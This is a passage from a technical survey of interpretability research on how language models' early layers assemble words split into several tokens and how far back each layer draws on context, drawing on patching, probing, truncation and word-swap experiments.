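Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six pieces and patched the whole state at the last piece, one layer at a time. For two-piece words that differ in the first piece, patching the state after layer 2, about 6 per cent of the depth, was enough to close 80 per cent of the gap. Three-piece words took until layer 5 and six-piece words until layer 6, or 19 per cent of the depth. The third piece therefore added three layers, and the next three pieces added one layer in total.

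How far back the differing piece is matters as well as the word's length. When three-piece words differed in the middle piece instead of the first, the state was sufficient by layer 3.

Part of the signal reaches the last piece through the middle pieces. "Ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in their first piece, so any difference between their states at "ic" and "ipa" must come from that piece. When the researchers replaced middle states like these in a run on the successful word with those from the failed word, canonicity at the last piece fell. At each middle position, the replacement had this effect in only two or three layers, which shifted about one layer later with each step along the word.

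Replacing all of a layer's middle states at once lowered canonicity by at most 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words. In the two-piece pairs, even a run on the wrong word has a similarity of about 0.43, so a complete failure there would mean a drop of only roughly half. The relay therefore carries a sizeable part of the signal but probably not most of it, and the last piece presumably gets the rest directly from the first.

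Words that the tokenizer splits go through similar intermediate steps. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes, the method that produced the descriptions of Diana, to "L|ay|la" in Qwen3-30B. It decoded the state at "ay" as "Lay" in the first layer and the state at "la" as "Layla" in the fifth. The paper also reports such partial words in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

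### Rotary and learned positions

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention carried information from the earlier piece to the last one and MLPs processed the result, but the number of layers this took varied widely. The table gives the first layer at which patching the state at the last piece closed at least 80 per cent of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Four pieces |
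|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 11 |
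| OPT 6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that models with rotary encoding take 1 to 5 layers to assemble word pieces, and models with learned positions take 5 to 10. Their most useful comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus but take one layer and five respectively. GPT-J is also the larger of the two, but OPT 6.7B is slightly larger than GPT-J and takes ten, so size does not explain the difference. The contrast is less clear when layers are counted as a share of depth. Pythia 1B, which uses rotary encoding, needs 19 per cent of its layers for two pieces, while GPT-2 XL, which uses learned positions, needs 15 per cent. The pairs also differ between models, because the researchers had to accept a much smaller canonicity gap for some models, down to 0.05 for GPT-Neo.

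They suggest that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute from two absolute positions which token comes just before. They haven't tested this. The figures for four-piece words are the hardest to reconcile with the local-processing hypothesis. In models with learned positions, assembling such a word takes 35 to 46 per cent of the layers, well past the hypothesis's 10 to 20 per cent. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which doesn't require local work to stop there, but no single boundary fits all models.

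It is not that the first layer of a GPT-2 model fails to notice which tokens belong together. Besides the positional terms described earlier, Kamoda and colleagues computed a term from the weights of GPT-2's first layer that depends only on the two tokens:

$$T_{t,s} = \frac{e_t\, W_{QK}\, e_s^{\top}}{\sigma_t\, \sigma_s}.$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_s$ are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalisation. For "iens", the two tokens in the vocabulary that score highest in head 7 are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", the top token in head 4 is "Liber". For "Jackson", head 7 gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

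To compare heads, they measured how well the term ranks common token pairs above other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 5 only 0.29. Some first-layer heads have therefore learned many of the pairs that make up words and names. Yet in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, patching the state after layer 1 closed just 2.3 per cent of Busigin and Pinter's gap. A head can prefer the right token before it copies enough for the model to assemble the word. (Kamoda and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, which was not among the twelve models, so a difference between sizes could also play a part.)

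A model should be able to switch this attention off at tokens that are already complete words, but Kamoda and colleagues didn't find where in the weights it does so.

### When the sentence reaches the word

In all the patching experiments, only a start token came before the word. The experiments show that early layers can assemble a word without context, but these layers might still mix in the surrounding sentence when there is one. Busigin and Pinter's last experiment addresses this possibility.

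They trained a simple probe to predict from an early state whether canonicity will turn out high or low. It consists of a single direction,

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert},$$

where the two averages are taken over the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. The score of a new state is its projection onto $\hat d$. They report the probability that a successful split outscores a failed one, which would be 0.5 for a useless probe. On isolated words in Llama 2-7B, the probe reached 0.94 at layer 2.

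Next they put split words into Wikipedia sentences and applied the direction they had fitted on isolated words, testing only words left out of the fitting. It still reached 0.91 at layer 2. At the depth where the patching experiments had located the assembly, moving from isolated words to sentences lowered the score by at most 0.04 in all twelve models, with a median drop of 0.004.

The same direction worked less well deeper in the model. Its score fell below 0.7 in Pythia 6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT 6.7B, and dropped less in GPT-J and Gemma 2. A probe fitted on words in sentences stayed accurate at these depths, so the states still contained the information, but in a different form. Both conditions use the same words and differ only in the preceding text. If the sentence had already strongly affected the early state, a direction learned without any sentence should have failed there too. Busigin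 and Pinter infer that context accumulates at the last piece only after the model has assembled the word.

This is fairly direct evidence about timing, but it concerns only one direction of a 4,096-dimensional space. The surrounding sentence could change many other directions by layer 2 without affecting the probe. The test also treats all text outside the word alike, including the word immediately before, which if anything makes the early transfer more striking but means the test doesn't separate distant context from near.

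In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-7B split words preceded by 100 tokens of the original text, then tried to recover each whole word from the state at its last piece. Without the preceding text, they saw the same trends but slightly lower success.

### Reading the word from the state

Recovering the word takes several more layers than the patching results might suggest. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the vocabulary entry whose input embedding lay closest to the state at the last piece. For artificially split words, the right entry came up often only from layer 8, and the success rate peaked at more than 80 per cent in layer 15. Patching had shown that the state after layer 2 usually suffices for two pieces. That early state has what the rest of the model needs to finish the word, but it does not yet look like the word's embedding. (Kaplan and colleagues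 also included splits of up to five pieces, which take longer.)

The model distinguishes real words from nonwords over a similar range of layers. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 multi-token words and made nonwords by shuffling their pieces, keeping first pieces first and last pieces last. A nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the state at the last piece was close to chance in the first layers, improved sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent accuracy in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61 per cent. The pieces up to that point also occur together often, so frequent co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the result at the last piece.

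Once a word is complete, its pieces become hard to read from the state. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from the state at each layer. At the last token of multi-token words and names, the probes' accuracy on both the preceding tokens and the current one dropped within the early layers. For single-token names, the probes still identified the preceding token nearly every time.

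From this pattern the researchers built a score for any sequence of tokens, based on the drop in probe probability between layers 1 and 9,

$$\delta(t, i) = P^{(1)}_i(x_{t+i} \mid h_t) - P^{(9)}_i(x_{t+i} \mid h_t),$$

where $P_i$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct token $i$ places away. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raise the score, and drops for tokens just outside lower it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9 per cent of the sequences the method picked out for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names. But it found under 2 per cent of the multi-token words in those articles, and for Llama-3-8b only about 5 per cent of its sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases such as "by per capita income". Erasure is therefore a clear average effect but a poor detector of individual words.

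"Erasure" may also be too strong. Kaplan and colleagues inserted states from the last piece of naturally split words into a prompt that asked Llama 2-7B to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote all the pieces in 64 per cent of cases. The pieces must still be recoverable from such a state, since the word determines them, but a linear probe trained on ordinary tokens can no longer detect them.

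### Lookup or continuous transformation

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces of a word and the MLPs then retrieve the whole word from an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. Attention from the second piece of a word to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent. MLP outputs also resembled the whole word a few layers before the residual stream did.

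The researchers tested this account on words split into pieces, such as "eat|ing". Removing only the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5 per cent of layers, cut recovery of the word from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This result is partly built into the method, because they removed the vectors that point towards the word and then measured whether the state pointed towards it. A second test avoids this problem by having the model name the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. The model succeeded in 88 per cent of cases normally, 74 per cent with random MLP outputs removed, and 41 per cent with the outputs resembling the country's name removed.

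Busigin and Pinter argue that layer 1's MLP must transform its input continuously instead of retrieving a stored entry, because they found no step or threshold when they multiplied its output by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, and then declined.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because it scales the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it. If the MLP had retrieved a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector would also move the state partway, and canonicity would rise just as smoothly. A test for a lookup would need to vary the signal from attention gradually and check whether the MLP's output jumps. The two accounts are also closer than the dispute suggests, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that a word may consist of several vectors and the model may retrieve it in more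 than one layer.

Individual neurons usually respond to more than one phrase. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compounds, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many, but nearly all also responded to many different unrelated token sequences. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when the researchers added the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", the total separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because the neurons' other triggers did not overlap.

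This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer recognise far more n-grams than it has neurons. It works well here because only one sequence of a given length can end at each token, so two n-grams of the same length never have to be represented there at once. A model could use it to store a very large lexicon without keeping each word in a single place, and its response would look continuous in many experiments. Gurnee and colleagues showed results for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers.

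The probes also found neurons for properties of a whole text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, mostly in the middle layers. This fits the local-processing hypothesis, although a search for single dedicated neurons could miss such information in early layers if it is spread over many neurons.

### Words that exist only in pieces

The paired method needs a single-token version of each word as its reference, so it excludes the words for which assembly matters most in practice, including rare words, technical terms and most names. For example, "libertarian" has no single-token form in GPT-2, so the method can't compute its canonicity in that model. Busigin and Pinter say it is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles such words.

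Some evidence suggests that early layers assemble words that the tokenizer splits by itself. The representation of "Layla" builds up piece by piece, and token erasure appears at the ends of naturally split words. But these results come from decoding and probing, not from patching a single component, and Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6 per cent of naturally split words from any layer. The model may never assemble those words at the last piece, or it may represent them in a form that the repetition prompt doesn't reveal.

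The patching evidence is also limited to English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that models that handle unusual splits well in English can fail on them in other languages, with large differences between models and tasks. Languages also differ in how much text fits into a few tokens. Mehta and colleagues calculated that Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same content in English. The hypothesis's ten tokens of local context therefore hold roughly as much in Odia as one token does in English.

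## Comparing states with and without the earlier text

The experiments on athletes and split words tested the effect of context along only a few directions of the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues also compared the whole state at a token when all the earlier text was present with the state when nearly all of that text was removed.

The researchers got the idea from their work on athletes, where putting "Mr" in front of "Michael Jordan" hardly changed the early states at the name. They wondered whether the same was true of early states at every token. If so, cutting a long text down to its last few tokens should leave the early states at the final token almost unchanged but change the later states a lot.

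### The truncation experiment

The team ran Pythia 2.8B on strings from the Pile, a large collection of text, and saved the state at each sampled token across the model's 32 layers. They then ran the model again on a truncated context containing only the sampled token and up to nine tokens immediately before it. A context of length 5 consists of the sampled token and the four before it.

For "Jordan" in the dinner sentence, a context of length 1 contains only "Jordan". A context of length 5 contains "tarian columnist asked Michael Jordan", which begins in the middle of a word. The longest truncated context, length 10, goes back only to "evening", so it leaves out the statistics department. The context would need 18 tokens to include the word "statistics".

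Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the state in the full text, as before, and $h_{t,k}^{(\ell)}$ for the state at the same token when the model sees only the last $k$ tokens. The team's measure is the mean-centred cosine similarity,

$$s_k^{(\ell)}(t) = \frac{\big(h_t^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}\big)\cdot\big(h_{t,k}^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}\big)}{\big\lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}\big\rVert\;\big\lVert h_{t,k}^{(\ell)} - \mu^{(\ell)}\big\rVert},$$

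where $\mu^{(\ell)}$ is the average state over all tokens at that layer. The result is 1 if the two states differ from the average in the same direction, and about 0 if they have nothing in common beyond the average. For each layer and context length, the team reported the median over tokens.

They subtracted the average because the states within a layer share a large common component, which makes the ordinary cosine high even for unrelated tokens. Suppose this component accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length of each of two states. The ordinary cosine is then 0.80 if the remaining parts are unrelated and 0.90 if they have a cosine of 0.5. The centred measure gives 0 and 0.5. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a related effect in Llama 3.1 70B, where the states of neighbouring layers often have a cosine close to 1, and attributes it to anisotropy, the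 tendency of a model's states to point in similar directions.

Centring removes only what all states have in common. If a few directions vary much more than the others, they still dominate the cosine similarity, and a change in a low-variance direction barely affects it.

### From a cosine to a shared fraction

An invented example shows how to read the numbers. Suppose that the centred state at a token is the sum of three independent parts,

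$$h - \mu = c + r + d,$$

where $c$ comes from the current token and has 60 per cent of the variance, $r$ comes from the recent tokens and has 30 per cent, and $d$ comes from distant text and has 10 per cent. If the total variance is 1, the squared lengths of the parts are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a space of many dimensions, independent parts are nearly at right angles, so the products between different parts are close to zero.

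A truncated context that keeps the recent tokens gives the state $c + r$. Its cosine with the full state is

$$\frac{(c+r+d)\cdot(c+r)}{\lVert c+r+d\rVert\,\lVert c+r\rVert} \approx \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{0.9}} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95.$$

If only the current token remains, the same calculation gives a cosine of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$. The squares of the two cosines, 0.90 and 0.60, are the fractions of the variance that remain after the earlier text is removed. A cosine of 0.95 therefore means the state has lost a tenth of its variance, which is more than the cosine suggests.

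If the part of the state that depends on distant text disappears when that text is removed, the squared cosine between the two states gives the fraction of variance they share. If unrelated content replaces that part, the cosine itself gives the fraction. A cosine of 0.95 could therefore mean that distant text accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance or about 5 per cent, and a cosine of 0.90 could mean 19 or 10 per cent.

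### High similarity, then a gradual fall

At layer 0, Nanda and colleagues found similarities above 0.9 but often below 0.95 when the model kept some of the preceding tokens. By the conversion above, the removed text accounts for between 5 and 19 per cent of the variance at these values. Similarity then fell gradually until about layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose at the last layer. Even with ten tokens of context, it usually stayed clearly below 1.

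The early states are therefore mostly local, but not entirely. The fall starts in the first layers and continues to nearly a third of the way up the model, whereas under the hypothesis it would start only after the early layers, which are the first 10 to 20 per cent.

The team guess that similarity rises at the end because the model clears out long-range information once no later layer can read it. The state at a token helps predict the next token and also carries information for use at later tokens, but predicting the next token often takes only the last few words. If the guess is right, similarity should start to rise several layers before the end, and the team were surprised that it rose only in the last one.

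The medians don't show the long tail of tokens with much lower similarity, many of them punctuation and common words. The choice of text may also matter. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile (Biderman et al., *Pythia*, 2023), so the experiment tested the model on the kind of text it was trained on.

### More than the token embedding

The high similarity in early layers could arise without any local processing. If each layer makes only a small update, the early state might still be mostly the current token's embedding, which is the same whatever came before. Removing the earlier text would then change early states little and later states more, only because later states have had more updates.

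The team answered this by comparing contexts of length 1 and length 5. Similarity was much higher with five tokens than with one, even just after layer 0. In the invented example, the four extra tokens raised the cosine from 0.77 to 0.95. They would have made hardly any difference if the early state were little more than the token embedding, so a gap of this kind shows that the first layer has already brought in a substantial amount from the neighbouring tokens.

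The comparison doesn't show that early layers favour recent tokens more than later layers do. In a hypothetical model, the embedding has six units of variance, and every layer adds three units from recent tokens and one from distant text. If all these contributions are independent, their shares change with depth as follows.

| Layers so far | Current token | Recent tokens | Distant text | Cosine, recent tokens kept | Cosine, current token only |
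|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 23% | 58% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 13% | 65% | 22% | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 4% | 72% | 24% | 0.87 | 0.21 |

No layer in this model specialises in any range, yet when the recent tokens are kept, the similarity between states with and without the earlier text starts high, falls for several layers and then flattens. The model also passes the team's test, because keeping the recent tokens makes a large difference from the first layer on.

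The example separates two claims that the experiment could support. In the imaginary model, 90 per cent of the early state's variance comes from the current token and its neighbours, so it is true that early states are mostly functions of recent tokens. But it is false that early layers specialise in local processing. To show specialisation, the ratio of distant to recent contributions would have to rise through the layers. With independent contributions, one can estimate this ratio from the curves as

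$$\frac{\text{distant}}{\text{recent}} \approx \frac{1 - s_5^2}{s_5^2 - s_1^2}.$$

In the table it is one third in every row.

### Do the layers specialise by distance?

A commenter on the team's post raised a similar objection. The curves for 5 and 10 tokens moved almost together, which suggested to them that the model incorporates text from 5 to 10 tokens back in the same layers as text from the last 5. The curve for the current token alone fell more steeply, but all three curves began to fall at the same point, so the steeper fall shows only that close context matters a lot, not that the model incorporates it first.

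The commenter also reasoned that whatever lowers the 10-token curve must come from more than ten tokens back. Since most of the drop happened in the early layers, they concluded that much of the model's use of distant tokens happens in those layers, contrary to what the hypothesis predicts.

The team replied that 5 and 10 tokens both count as short distances, since text that close is usually in the same sentence. The hypothesis is that early layers depend less on text 100 tokens back than later layers do, not that some layers cover the last five tokens and others the last ten. Roughly parallel curves are compatible with this.

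The commenter partly agreed. The two curves should have diverged if there was a soft boundary between 5 and 10 tokens, but they would stay together if the boundary was much further back. In that case, it was unclear why the team had not tested longer contexts.

The parallel curves can even be read as support for the team's claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the squared similarities start at 0.92 for ten tokens and 0.88 for five, and that both fall by 0.20 over the first ten layers. The difference between them, the share from the five tokens in between, stays at 4 per cent, while the share from beyond ten tokens grows from 8 to 28 per cent. In the imaginary model with identical layers, both shares would have grown in proportion. Truly parallel curves would therefore indicate that distant text contributes more relative to nearby text as depth increases. Curves that merely fall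 in the same layers would not establish whether it does, and the two patterns could look similar on a plot.

Neither reading shows which distances beyond ten tokens matter, because the experiment groups them all together. The text that lowers similarity at layer 2 might be the beginning of the same sentence, 15 tokens back, or the topic of a page, 500 tokens back. Testing contexts of 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens would help distinguish these cases. If 20 tokens were enough to bring similarity close to 1 in the early layers but not the middle ones, the hypothesis would need only a slightly longer definition of "local". If it took 200 tokens in the early layers, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

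The commenter also suggested looking directly at how far back attention heads attend, but warned that some attention may be irrelevant because the weights must sum to one.

### Other effects of cutting a prompt

Removing text does more than remove its content. The weights that the commenter mentioned are one example. Take a single head in the first layer, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its attention that goes to the text the researcher removes. Let $o^{\text{far}}$ and $o^{\text{near}}$ be the outputs the head would give if it attended only to the removed or only to the remaining tokens, each at its original position. The difference between the full and truncated outputs is then

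$$o^{\text{full}} - o^{\text{cut}} = \alpha\,\big(o^{\text{far}} - o^{\text{near}}\big) + \big(o^{\text{near}} - o^{\text{cut}}\big).$$

This adapts an equation from *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026), which deals with a practical version of the same problem. To save computation, engineers store the keys and values a model computed for a passage and reuse them when the passage appears after other text. The stored vectors are then slightly wrong, because the model computed them without that text.

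If the removed tokens contributed nothing, $o^{\text{far}}$ would be zero, but the first term would not. If a head gave these tokens a fifth of its attention, removing them would redistribute that fifth and multiply each remaining token's weight by 1.25, which would change the state even though no content was lost.

The second term covers changes of position. In a model with rotary encoding, such as Pythia, attention depends on the distance between two tokens (*RelaxKV*, 2026). Cutting off the beginning of a text shifts all the remaining tokens equally, so the distances between them stay the same. Only the special token at the start gets closer to them, ending up at most ten places from the sampled token when it might have been hundreds of places away. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* describes the same two changes in reused passages, which lose the text before them and move closer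 to the start. Together, these changes put the stored keys and values at a median relative distance of 0.34 to 0.45 from the correct ones.

Models with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, have a larger problem because the state includes a vector for the token's position. Removing the first 295 tokens moves a token from position 300 to position 5, which changes its state even if the removed tokens contributed nothing.

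*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that states at the first position generally have more than ten times the norm of those elsewhere, and that attention heads use that position as a default target. *APE* (2025) found that in two Llama 3 models, beyond the first layer, the key at the first position points in almost exactly the same direction whichever token comes first. A token that becomes the first in a truncated prompt could therefore lose much of what distinguishes it from other tokens.

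In GPT-2 Small, the very long first states are absent from the early layers and the final layer. If truncation turned many ordinary tokens into resting positions, similarity would be high at first, low in the middle and higher again at the end, much like the curve for Pythia. The team probably avoided most of this effect, because their single-token prompts began with the special start token and because a median is not sensitive to a few extreme cases. Full stops and line breaks may be an exception, as they suspected. The special token is also an unusual context for the tokens that follow it. In Pythia, as a reader of Google DeepMind's second post noted, the same token marks the start and end of a text and fills unused positions. Truncation can place it directly before a fragment such as "tarian", which rarely begins a text.

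The commenter also recognised a different weakness in the later part of the curve. Once two states differ slightly, later layers can enlarge the difference without reading anything more from the distant text. Suppose a first-layer head brings a little information about "statistics" to "Jordan", and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 use it to add facts about the statistician. Similarity would fall throughout those layers, even though the information from the distant text arrived in layer 1.

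Distant information can also reach a token through its neighbours. If no head could attend more than four tokens back, the state would depend on four earlier tokens after one layer, eight after two layers and twelve after three. A context of ten tokens would then reproduce the states in the first two layers exactly, but not from the third layer onward. A falling curve therefore shows that more distant text affects the state, but not that the heads in those layers attend further back.

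Neither problem affects layer 0, because no earlier layer could have amplified a difference or passed on information. Its similarity of less than 1 must come from first-layer attention, either because heads attended directly to the removed tokens or because truncation changed the weights on the remaining ones. The layer 0 values are therefore the easiest to interpret, and they count against a strict version of the local-processing hypothesis.

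Simple controls could measure the side effects of cutting the text. Removing only a few tokens from the beginning of a long text should leave the final state almost unchanged, so any loss of similarity would mostly reflect the cut itself. Researchers could also keep the whole text but, in every layer, stop the last ten tokens from attending to anything before them. This would keep all positions the same, although the attention weights would still add up to one over the remaining tokens.

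### Similar tests on other models

No direct replication of the experiment on a newer model appears to have been published. The closest work is *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), which studies sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Dooms and Wilhelm suspected that many of these features merely encode the last token or two, and compared full states in GPT-2 Small with states computed from only the last few tokens. They found that states computed from three tokens generally approximated the full states adequately throughout the network.

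This result may not contradict the fall that the Google DeepMind team saw in Pythia, even though it suggests that three tokens are enough in every layer and that early layers are not special. Dooms and Wilhelm report plain cosine similarity and do not mention subtracting an average, so the common component may have raised their values, as in the earlier example where a centred similarity of 0.5 became a plain cosine of 0.90. Dooms and Wilhelm also needed only an approximation good enough to improve their autoencoders, which is less demanding than showing that distant text has no effect.

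A second test compared the last-token states of 38,000 prompts with states the model computes from only a start token and one other token. Across several models and all layers, the full state was very similar to at least one of these single-token states, and the one for the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest. The current token thus strongly influences the state even in late layers.

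Their autoencoders provide some evidence that does not depend on cosines. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector for each token, starting from the state the model computes without context, so that the other features could concentrate on what context adds. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the states of layer 12 with the output of an ordinary autoencoder raised the model's loss by 7.6 per cent, and with the table by only 4.5 per cent. At layer 20 the figures were 15.5 and 12.1 per cent. The table removed about two-fifths of the damage at layer 12 and about a fifth at layer 20, as one would expect if the current token accounts for less of the state with depth. (They had trained these autoencoders only briefly, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

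An earlier study, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), applied truncation to single neurons, removing the preceding tokens step by step and recording how strongly each neuron still responded to a chosen token. Averaged over 100 neurons in each layer, the response persisted with much less context in early layers than in later ones. The averages declined smoothly, but individual neurons' responses typically changed abruptly when an important token was removed. The gradual fall in Pythia's median similarity could likewise reflect many abrupt changes, with different tokens losing important context at different distances.

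Other measures also suggest that early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens. In BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that the closest neighbours contribute most in the first layers and tokens more than ten places away contribute most in deeper ones. In Llama 3.2-1B, a more recent model, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the entropy of the states, a measure of their variety, keeps growing up to longer context lengths in deeper layers. Neither study tested how much a particular state changes when the earlier text is removed.

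## Measuring the reach of each layer

Truncating a prompt shows how much a state depends on text before one chosen cutoff. Several groups have tried to estimate how far back each layer reaches, using either the states or the attention weights. Most find that reach grows with depth. Results that seem to conflict usually come from measuring different things.

### Entropy and implicit windows

If a layer used only the last ten tokens, its states at the 1,000th token of many texts should be about as varied as its states at the 20th. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* makes this kind of comparison in Llama 3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and states of 2,048 dimensions. The researchers took 262,144 texts of at least 1,024 tokens from the Pile and saved each layer's states at tokens 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. For every combination of layer and position,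 they trained an autoencoder that turns a state into a string of 8,192 zeros and ones and then rebuilds the state from the string. The training penalises bits that vary together, so that the entropies of the single bits can simply be added. If $p_i$ is the share of texts in which bit $i$ is on, the estimate is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The printed formula omits the second term in the usual entropy of a bit, which covers the cases where the bit is off. The estimates came close to the true values on artificial vectors with a known entropy of up to 512 bits.

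In Llama, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, always below 700 bits. Deeper layers levelled off after more tokens and at higher values. The researchers infer that each layer has a limited bandwidth, and therefore an implicit context window beyond which it discards or distorts information. They add that this window need not be an unbroken stretch of recent text, because new information might overwrite only part of what an old token contributed. Since they sampled positions at powers of two, the curves show where a window ends only to within a factor of two.

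Inferring distance from entropy is also imprecise. If a head averaged equally over all preceding tokens and their contributions were independent, the variance of the average after $n$ tokens would be $1/n$ of a single token's variance. The head's output would vary less as the text grew longer, even though it depended on every token. A layer of such heads would have unlimited reach, but its entropy would level off early.

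In the same study, however, the entropy of the state at the last token fell as the researchers added examples to Llama prompts made of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. They interpret this as the model removing information that the task doesn't need. In both cases, the entropy doesn't identify the tokens that cause the variety.

### Swapping one word at a time

A more direct method is to change one word and see how far the effect spreads. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows to structure-yoked…*, took 600-word passages without punctuation or capitals and replaced single words with likely alternatives, which another language model had suggested. In the dinner sentence, they might replace "statistics" with "history" and measure the change at "Jordan", 15 words later. For each unit of each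 layer, they computed

$$\theta(\Delta) = \operatorname{average}\,\big|u_{k+\Delta} - u^{*}_{k+\Delta}\big|,$$

where $u$ is the unit's activation in the original passage, $u^{*}$ its activation after the swap, $k$ the position of the swapped word and $\Delta$ the distance from it. They divided the result by $\theta(0)$ and called the curve an integration window.

In the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, the best fit in every layer was a mixture of two shapes:

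$$\frac{\theta(\Delta)}{\theta(0)} \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The exponential part shrinks by the same factor with every word, while the power-law part falls more and more slowly, so it has a long tail. The median share of the power law, $c$, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. The exponential rate $b$ fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6, so the fraction of the exponential part that remains after each further word rose from about 1 per cent to about half. The power-law exponent $a$ halved, from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12.

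Combining these medians gives rough early and late windows. The medians come from different layers, so the following figures are only illustrative.

| | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a swap 1 word back | 6% | 55% |
| Effect of a swap 15 words back | 0.6% | 7% |
| Effect of a swap 100 words back | 0.1% | 3% |
| Share of the summed effects from more than 10 words back | 24% | 79% |
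| Share of the summed squares from more than 10 words back | 0.1% | 15% |

How local the early layers appear depends on how one adds up the effects of individual words. A single distant word has almost no influence on the early window, but a 600-word passage contains hundreds of distant words, and their effects add up to about a quarter of the total. If the effects of different words are independent, however, their squares add up to the variance of the state, and by that measure distant text hardly matters early on. Squaring the averages probably understates distant text's share, since an average hides the occasional swap with a large effect.

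The late window is clearly longer by either measure. Skrill and Norman-Haignere also found that in LLaMA, a larger model, the windows lengthened mainly because the power law's share grew, while the two rates changed little. RoBERTa, which uses context from both directions, had symmetric windows that lengthened much as GPT-2's did.

An untrained GPT-2 had flat windows in all layers, apart from a peak at the swapped word itself. The short windows in early layers must therefore come from training, at least in GPT-2. The test was not run on LLaMA, where rotary encoding might favour nearby words even before training.

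In later layers, the window also depends on sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five 12-word sentences without marking the boundaries, then compared the effects of swapping words equally far back in the same sentence and in the previous one. If only distance mattered, the difference would be zero. The median difference was 0.003 in layer 1 but 0.074 by layer 12, where words in the previous sentence had less influence. The effect was similar for 8-word and 36-word sentences and somewhat smaller in natural paragraphs. Early layers thus seem to use nearby words whether or not a sentence has just ended. This is compatible with Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention treats split words differently from ordinary word pairs, because the boundary test used only single-token words.

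Liu and Ding (2025) found a similar limit in models' final predictions. They compared predictions from a local window with predictions from the full text and concluded that models rely mainly on words in the same sentence or clause. They measured the output, so their results don't show how far back each layer looks.

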